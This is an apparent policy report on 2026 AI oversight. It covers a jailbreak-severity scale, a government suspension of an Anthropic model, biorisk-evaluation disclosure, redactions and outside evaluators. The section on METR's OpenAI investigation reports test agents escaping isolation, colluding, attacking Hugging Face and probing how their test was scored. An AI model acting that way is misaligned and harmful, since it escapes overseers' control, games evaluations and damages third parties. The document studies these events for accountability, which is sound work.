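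Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Raters consider how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other factors.

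A jailbreak's severity rating can depend entirely on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell flaw would have been rated severe in December 2021, when the flaw was disclosed, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

Amazon's finding would also rate zero if, as Anthropic says, other models could do the same. The scale therefore incorporates Anthropic's position in the June argument. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to measure the harm it adds, but it reveals little about whether a minor bypass is a sign of a worse one. The draft partly allows for this by letting raters raise a score but never lower it. CNAS proposed a similar set of questions but wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to answer them, which would stop a developer from grading its own failures.

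### Whether the report reduced the danger

The technique that Amazon reported now almost never works on Fable 5. The safety gain depends on whether the technique gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. If GPT-5.5 and several other models gave the same help throughout June, blocking it in one model removed almost no danger. The benefit could have been large if officials were right to fear that the bypass led to something worse, or if a hostile group was using it.

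The shutdown itself may have done some harm, because defenders lost the models too. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports on an open letter arguing that the order took the best models away from the people who protect networks. But the signatories also said that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" compared with others they used. Both claims can be true, but the second weakens the first, because defenders who could switch to a nearly equal model did not lose much in under three weeks. Attackers who could switch were not held back much either.

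The order may have encouraged more countries to join the race. Politicians in France and Britain told their countries to stop depending on technology that Washington could switch off, and Nolan reports renewed calls in Europe for home-grown AI. In most of the race models, more competitors increase the danger. But building a leading model takes years and a great deal of money, so speeches in June are weak evidence that any new competitor will appear.

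The best argument for the order is that it got results. Anthropic had a better safeguard running 19 days after the shutdown and had made promises that could matter more than the safeguard. Developers don't always respond so quickly to a private report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply when he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced guidance on building a chemical weapon. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for several developers, finds that these developers listen but dispute the severity and set their own deadlines.

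Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before telling the government, so Anthropic might have fixed it without the order. But Anthropic considered the behaviour borderline and low-risk, and without pressure it might have decided that the fix wasn't worth the extra blocked requests. The order very probably sped up the fix. A public deadline of a week or two might have done the same while leaving the model available.

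### The commercial cost

It is hard to say how much revenue the shutdown cost. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that two company-wide revenue figures taken about two and a half months apart can't isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension. They can at least give a sense of scale. In May, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year:

company revenue over 19 days = $47 billion × 19 ÷ 365 = $2.4 billion

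The loss was probably a small part of that. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and customers could still pay for Anthropic's other models.

Investors reacted mildly. Yellow's *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5* reported a fall of 3.7 percent in a contract tied to the company's value, which is a thin market and a poor guide. The forecasting company FutureSearch made a more careful estimate by comparing its forecasts from before and after the order. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives these figures:

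| Forecast | Before the order | During the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going public before May 21, 2027 | about 88% | about 78% |
| Median value 90 days after going public | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Low-end value (10th percentile) | $750 billion | $627 billion |

The median rose because SpaceX had just gone public at a very high price. The order mainly made bad outcomes more likely. FutureSearch estimated that half to three-quarters of that damage disappeared once the government lifted the controls. Anthropic filed publicly for its share sale on October 26 and, according to FutureSearch, priced it on November 18, about four weeks earlier than the forecast's median.

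Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the government could impose similar restrictions again and that the company's reputation could suffer whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but from the separate Pentagon dispute in February. Fortune (2026) reported that the Defense Department said in June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since that dispute.

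The lasting cost to Anthropic therefore looks small for a company valued at $965 billion. On June 12 the controls had no end date, so no one could have known the cost would be small. A smaller developer with only one good model might not have survived losing it for three weeks.

### What developers and testers may learn from it

If a serious finding can take a model off the market, a developer has a strong reason to argue that the finding isn't serious. Suppose a developer learns of a jailbreak and expects a 20 percent chance of a $500 million shutdown if it tells officials that the problem is grave, but only a 5 percent chance if it calls the problem minor:

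gain from calling it minor = (20% − 5%) × $500 million = $75 million

If the worst likely response were a temporary restriction costing $20 million, the gain would be only $3 million. CNAS recommends a graded response, from a simple fix, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to a full shutdown for the worst cases. Lenders are usually similarly flexible when an auditor's doubts put a borrower in default.

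But officials say that Anthropic brought the order on itself by playing the finding down. If other developers believe this, they may think that calling a problem minor makes a shutdown more likely, which would give them a reason to be candid. They might also conclude that it is safest to do whatever officials ask, even when officials are wrong about the danger. One person told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House".

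The order could also discourage AI developers from being open with the government, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned. Anthropic's new commitments make it harder for Anthropic to withhold information, but other developers may not have made the same commitments.

The order showed outsiders that a few phone calls can remove a competitor's best product within a day. Nothing suggests that Amazon wanted this. But the government had no standing procedure for reproducing a reported jailbreak and testing it on other models before acting. One would have made an exaggerated report much less useful to a rival. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that a planned federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities would likely sort jailbreak reports too.

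By contrast, an honest tester who wants a flaw fixed may hesitate to report it, because the report could deprive millions of people of a model or upset a developer whose cooperation the tester needs for future tests. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking about their company having "snitched".

So far, the evidence of change is better for reporting rules than for people's behaviour. After the order, Anthropic opened a programme through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it doesn't pay but requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other affected developers. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic still required researchers to join a closed programme and sign a confidentiality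 agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the government had punished Anthropic over cyber abilities, not weapons.

By August, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had not followed and still excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. But not all researchers had stopped disclosing their findings, since by then someone had disclosed a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

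Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners before its general release. If government reviews before release become routine, officials will learn more about dangerous models before the public can use them. Developers will also have more reason to care how early results look, because a bad one could delay a release.

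## What developers publish about biological-risk tests

When Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in software, defenders could fix those flaws. Biological dangers can rarely be fixed as quickly, so a detailed report may help an attacker more than anyone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this conflict the "transparency-security trade-off". Developers deal with it by leaving a lot out of their reports, but much of what they omit would be harmless to publish.

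### What the tests measure

A biological-risk evaluation tries to measure how much an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so evaluators use stand-ins: benchmark questions about relevant facts or mistakes in laboratory work, red-teaming and uplift studies. In an uplift study, the people without the model have only ordinary tools, such as web search:

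uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 60 science graduates each plan a difficult but harmless laboratory task, half of them with the model's help. If 12 of the 30 who use the model produce a workable plan, compared with 6 of the 30 who don't, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological-risk tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Benchmarks are the easiest tests to compare between developers, but models soon reach the top scores, and it is unclear what those scores imply about real danger. Epoch AI found that developers publish too little about their other kinds of test for outsiders to interpret the results.

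### Which details could help an attacker

In the invented study, the developer could safely publish the number of participants, the 20-point uplift and the uplift it would have considered alarming, because none of these would help anyone build a weapon. The conclusion is usually safe to publish too, because readers can learn of a possible danger from it without learning how to exploit it. After releasing Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

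Test questions are riskier to publish, because they and their answers may contain knowledge that an attacker lacks. A full account of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that evaluators use to get a model's best performance, is also riskier, because someone else could follow the same steps. An exact description of a weakness in the safeguards is dangerous at least until the developer fixes it. Even a test's conclusion can be risky if it points attackers to a model that can provide dangerous knowledge and has weak safeguards.

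The Frontier Model Forum sorts this information into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, main findings, limitations and an example question with any hazardous parts removed | Outsiders can judge the results, at little risk |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full descriptions of possible attacks, detailed methods and interpretation, and elicitation | Experts can improve the tests, but publication could guide misuse |
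| Private | The developer, the evaluator and sometimes security agencies | Specific weaknesses, training data and private sets of questions | Wider sharing would do more harm than good |

Eight of the 18 items on the forum's list, including the main findings, can change tier depending on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, evaluators may publish little more than its overall risk level. If a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want more openness than usual, because there is less to hide and outsiders need the details to check the claim.

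Withholding details about dangerous capabilities makes sense as a way to prevent misuse, but it leaves the public with the least evidence about the most dangerous models. It also gives a developer with bad results a respectable reason to say little about them.

Experts disagreed most about whether developers should publish details of their elicitation. Many wanted them to, but the forum found no consensus and put this item in the middle tier. The forum suggests that developers could at least publish how many hours they spent on elicitation, which would help readers judge whether a poor result reflects a weak model or too little effort in testing.

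### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria cover how a test relates to a real threat, how evaluators built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and people scored, and what the developer concluded. The researchers revised the standard after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

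One criterion is whether the developer states which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it decided this before running the test. In the researchers' example, science undergraduates score 60 percent on a fairly easy test. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, while one that scores higher needs more testing. A developer that commits to 60 percent in advance can't quietly raise the threshold after seeing a score of 65.

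STREAM also lets a developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing points if the developer gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body.

A report can earn full marks for completely describing a badly designed test, so a high score doesn't mean that the test was good or that the model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues intended the scoring to work this way, since readers can spot a bad test only if they know how it worked.

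### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model before or after adding safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. The first test estimates what an attacker could do with the model after stealing it or getting past its safeguards. The second estimates what an attacker could get from the model while the safeguards are working. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should publish both sets of results.

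They illustrated the argument with an experiment on chemistry questions. As outsiders, they had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge by scores on about 400 multiple-choice questions mild enough that models almost never refused to answer. Then they had an AI rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

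| Model | Score for knowledge | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if only their knowledge is considered. Counting only refusals makes o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would be more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards. These models are now old, and 39 requests are too few for precise rates, but relying on one measure would cause the same problem with newer models.

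Bowen and colleagues argue that safeguards are worth testing even on a model that knows too little to be dangerous, because the developer will need them to work on its next, more capable model and should find out early whether they do. They accept the objection that making a version without safeguards creates something worth stealing, and they recommend strict limits on access. That seems reasonable for a large developer, but a small one may struggle to protect such a model.

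### What the published reports left out

Bowen and colleagues reviewed six developers' reports and found detailed results from before and after safeguards only in OpenAI's report on o1. Google reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place, and wrote that refusals had become more frequent without saying how frequent. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't define the term or report results for the safeguarded version. Meta published one sentence about its chemical, biological and nuclear tests of Llama 3.1. DeepSeek and Alibaba reported no tests of dangerous capabilities.

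*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, chosen from the most detailed available, so other developers' reports were probably worse. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of the 23 criteria that applied to it. The best-documented test in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. In OpenAI's report on o3, one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22.

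All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. No developer published an example question, a full account of elicitation or a clear statement of what results would have changed its conclusion. One of Anthropic's tests was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the much harder skill of planning. The reports came out before STREAM existed, so the developers could not have followed it. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends publishing an example question, with the hazardous parts removed.

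Meta was not much more open about its next generation of models, Llama 4. It mentioned expert-designed tests but disclosed neither their methods nor their scope, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers rarely explain why their test results indicate that a model is safe, even though the models often score well. A fuller list of scores wouldn't provide that explanation. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain how it had reached that judgement or what result would have led it to conclude that a model could already do so.

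### Anthropic's reports in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, which assess its models together and are due every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each report must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain notable changes since the previous one. The company also promises to mark every cut in the public version and to try to give a brief reason. The contents page of the February report lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted", so readers can't tell what it covered.

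The second Risk Report, a 186-page document published in August, disclosed a failure in Anthropic's safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

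A company that cut everything harmful to its reputation would probably not have published those numbers. In September, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) also described attempts to misuse Claude in biology, which tests of a model cannot reveal.

Outside checking of biological tests has improved less. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed, based on the public evidence. But the conclusion rested heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may have been too low.

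Anthropic had let outside organisations examine a near-final version of the model for other dangers, such as acting autonomously, but did not disclose any outside check for biological dangers. Such a check was clearly possible, because SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had recently assessed a Risk Report with access to unpublished evidence.

These changes are Anthropic's own and are poor evidence of what other developers now do.

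### Looking for a case of understating

None of these reviews shows that a developer knowingly understated the danger its evidence showed. In a few cases, though, readers could easily have come away too reassured.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report may have understated the model's danger by comparing its scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. One of these comparisons favors the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, outscoring most specialists is much more alarming than outscoring an earlier model. Reed and colleagues found no evidence that Google left out the comparison to make the results less alarming.

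OpenAI tested o3 with a version of SecureBio's laboratory troubleshooting test that was too easy to show the model's improvement over the older o1. In that version, the model picks one correct answer, and both models scored 59 percent. SecureBio later ran a stricter version, in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. OpenAI appears to have reported its result honestly, since it stated which version it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report.

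Anthropic's February rating was too favourable because nobody had noticed that the filters were off. METR (2026) found a different weakness in the same report. After seeing unpublished material, it judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. That conclusion may still be correct.

A developer's deliberate understatement of a biological danger would be hard to detect. Few people attempt biological attacks, so most likely nothing would happen, and the reassuring report would appear to have been right. Auditors are easier to check, because researchers can count the companies that went bankrupt without a warning.

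McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Independent researchers can measure a car's exhaust or follow a drug's patients, but they usually can't rerun a private biological test on a version of a model without safeguards. They also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

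A capable model may also score low because the test was narrow or because safeguards blocked its answers. A developer can also change the threshold instead of the score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes were sensible or merely convenient for the company.

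### Cuts for safety and cuts for reputation

The simplest way to check whether safety justifies omitting a detail is to ask how an attacker would use it. An attacker has no obvious use for the number of questions, the experts' average score or whether safeguards were on during the test, so safety is a poor reason to omit them. It is a much better reason to withhold test questions or elicitation methods. But elicitation methods are also commercially valuable, so a developer could withhold them for both reasons.

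Anthropic and OpenAI both published human scores for SecureBio's test, while Google DeepMind did not. If two companies could publish a figure without any apparent danger, a third would need to explain why it can't.

This method doesn't work when what a developer withholds depends on the result. A cautious developer and one protecting its reputation would both withhold more when the results are bad, and their reports could look identical. Developers could reduce the problem by deciding what to withhold before running the test.

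Stated reasons for cuts help only if they are specific. The notice at the front of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists company secrets, information useful to attackers and unfinished analyses in a single sentence, so readers can't tell which reason applies to which cut. Anthropic's newer policy of marking each cut is better, though the company says that its explanations will often be very general and that its list of acceptable reasons is incomplete.

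California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, is stricter. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), developers may cut material from what they publish only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each kind of cut and keep the full version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

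Protecting a company's reputation is not on that list, and an investigator could later use the retained originals to expose a dishonest cut. But many things can count as a "trade secret." An analysis written for the California State Assembly before the bill passed also noted that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose. A developer could probably comply by running an easy test and reporting it accurately.

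Bowen and colleagues want developers to send full methods and results to a government AI institute, which would write a summary for the public. They also want developers to give officials access to the model without its safeguards. Officials need this access because the full report would let them spot a misleading cut, but not an ability that the developer never looked for. However, a developer may be less candid if it fears that officials will respond as they did to the Fable 5 jailbreak.

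The last proposal is to show the original to a second evaluator. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers say whether they accept the stated reasons for cuts, whether the cuts balance secrecy and openness fairly, and whether any cut passage matters to a disagreement they have with the company. They can do this without revealing the cut text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that for an earlier review, METR had read five passages missing from the public version.

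METR's criticism of the February report shows that such a reviewer can publicly disagree with the developer. A contract that lets the developer block publication would remove most of the benefit.

Anthropic's policy requires this review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, so heavy cuts to a biological section do not trigger it on their own. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review anyway, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. At least 200 employees see the full text and can object to a misleading cut. They know the work far better than an outsider would, but they work for the company whose reputation is at stake.

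## Outside evaluators' findings: who controls publication and what follows

An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model or look inside the developer's systems, and the developer usually sets conditions on what the evaluator may publish. Those conditions have loosened over time but still depend largely on goodwill. Publication also seems to change less than either side might expect. In a study of 449 evaluation reports, few serious findings led to a specific fix that the developer publicly credited to the evaluator.

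### Who grants access and who pays

METR ran its first pilots, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, under non-disclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and it did not want people to think it had audited either model.

Evaluators don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its June 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. An evaluator working without the developer can publish whatever it likes but learns nothing about how the developer trains, monitors or uses its models. METR's recent evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, by contrast, were partnerships with those companies.

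Developers either invite or hire evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the developer controls the terms in both cases. Payment can create a conflict of interest, and an invited evaluator may still face limits on what it can report.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers ran 68 percent of the evaluations, and some outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

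METR is funded by donations, though developers give it access to models and free credits to use them. This makes it less dependent on developers than a fee would, because credits can't cover salaries. But only a handful of developers have unreleased models for an evaluator to study, so losing access to one could end a large part of its work, whereas an auditor who loses a client still has other clients' accounts to check.

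### What a developer can cut

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two common arrangements. In one, the evaluator publishes its report after the developer has reviewed it and possibly removed material. In the other, the developer publishes a summary of the evaluator's main findings, so readers never see the evaluator's wording.

The cuts to a published evaluation can be modest. Sato, commenting for METR, listed what it had removed from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report. None of these cuts affected METR's conclusions. For its later Frontier Risk Report, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared, but they had no editorial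 control.

Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, set out four levels of public disclosure: nothing, only the fact that an assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence and reasoning. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits, under which the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any cut was material to its conclusions.

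Suppose an evaluator reports that a developer's monitoring system caught 120 of 200 test cases. Removing the software's name changes little for the reader, but removing the number 120 hides the result. A reader who sees only a blacked-out line can't tell which was removed. The evaluator can address this without revealing the redacted text by stating whether the redaction is material, though the reader still has to trust the evaluator's judgement of what counts as material.

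An exit clause is much more powerful than a right to make cuts, because it lets the developer stop the findings from coming out at all. In an invented example, evaluators carry out ten assessments and find serious problems in three. Developers then block two of those three reports:

share of all assessments that found serious problems = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%

share of published reports that describe serious problems = 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5%

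Every published report is accurate, but the public record makes the industry look more than twice as safe as it is. Charnock and colleagues mention a version of the exit clause that still requires the developer to disclose the purpose and dates of the blocked assessment. Readers would then know that two reports were missing and could suspect that the findings were bad, which would make developers less eager to use the clause. Charnock and colleagues see exit clauses as a way to win over reluctant developers, but want guarantees that developers cannot block findings.

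A developer that decides case by case when to invite evaluators can also skew the record, because it may invite them when it expects good results. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer evaluators who stay permanently, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns, however, that evaluators who work inside companies on the companies' terms may come to serve the developers' needs instead of the public's. Rotating staff and delaying their moves to jobs at AI companies would help, although there are few qualified evaluators to rotate.

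### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. Eight days later it agreed to let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises.

METR's investigators planned to stay two days but worked on site for six, over three visits. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers.

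OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted in its second draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR estimated that the records covered just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main communication channel. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

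The investigators could not run the main model involved in the incident, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers, and could not search OpenAI's systems directly. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the incident. The investigators checked samples by hand, but METR expects that some errors remain.

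METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free model credits. OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning over 100 times. OpenAI allowed only thirty quotations in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures, such as details of the records' length. METR stated at the front of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had cut nothing important to the report's conclusions.

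The limits on scope probably kept more from the public than the cuts did. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, June 26 to July 13, which excluded earlier misbehaviour during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and METR also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the planned repairs would be adequate. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its next model would want to know these things. METR listed the exclusions, so it did not understate what it had found, but a narrow agreement can keep bad news out of a report even if nothing is cut.

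The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thought a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. METR thought narrower inquiries that quickly establish the basic facts could also be useful, and its work at OpenAI was one of these.

METR acknowledged knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of its decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating cuts. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that they are wrong. But readers can't judge how the emphasis changed, because the earlier version was never published.

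One reader, commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI, not METR, for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice and gave them more data each time, which a company interested only in appearances might not have done.

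### The lawsuit and what caused it

On November 16, less than three months after METR's report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations, and to impose penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation.

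The incident, rather than METR's report, appears to have caused the lawsuit. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta in early September as having been "engaged with this incident since the start". According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of attorneys general that demanded more openness from OpenAI also based its complaint on the breach itself. Hugging Face already knew about the attack and OpenAI had announced it before METR published, so METR's silence would not have kept it secret.

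The central accusations also concern OpenAI's safeguards and oversight, which METR had agreed not to examine. The state had its own sources. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. On September 30, Bonta's office had also subpoenaed OpenAI for information.

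The complaint, as Xinhua describes it, puts the number of attacking agents at about 700. This is METR's figure, but the state could also have taken it from the report OpenAI published the same day, which was partly informed by METR's work. The lawsuit would hardly have been weaker if the complaint had said "hundreds", as its opening paragraphs do.

OpenAI uses the investigation in its defence. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson who listed the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" among the company's responses to the incident. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. Both claims could be true, because a company can share information freely with evaluators it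 has invited while being slow to answer a prosecutor.

The incident also led OpenAI to slow its model development temporarily and promise better-isolated test environments, with tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It would have had strong reasons to do this without METR. The investigation may have had more influence on the access developers later offered evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators permanently, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators employee-like access. METR had shown that outsiders could work inside OpenAI during a crisis without an obvious disaster for the company. However, it had already spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March, and the summer's incidents put pressure on every developer to offer something.

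### Publishing the evidence itself

A month later, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their verdicts. Cotra writes that developers' claims about whether they might lose control of their AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should investigate open questions as scientists do and let readers reach their own conclusions.

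Developers have tended to give outside evaluators a smaller role than this. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm developers' claims, add independent methods and supplement their expertise, "where appropriate". An evaluator whose job is to confirm claims might never look into a danger if the developer has made no clear claim about it.

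Cotra expects three benefits from publishing evidence. First, developers could copy one another's safety methods. They now learn about these methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Second, scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards. A catastrophe would harm them, but they would gain much less than employees from faster progress, so they would probably accept more delay for safety. Third, the public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly one.

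The last benefit seems the most secure, because readers who see only a verdict have almost no way to tell whether the investigation was careful. The first has a drawback that Cotra does not fully address. A report detailed enough for a competitor to copy a monitoring system may also reveal how the developer trains its agents. In the race models, publicity about capabilities can make close rivals more reckless. Evidence about safeguards should carry less of this risk, provided that evaluators can separate it from evidence about capabilities.

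Readers of METR's report on Hugging Face can follow the investigators' reasoning, but they cannot look for patterns that the investigators missed. The report explains its methods at length, but METR did not publish its code or its instructions to the AI agents that read the records. Readers also see at most thirty raw quotations from about 1,300 records. These limits make it hard to fully accept Cotra's view that the report came close to the ideal and that a careful reader's interpretation of it is about as good as Cotra's own.

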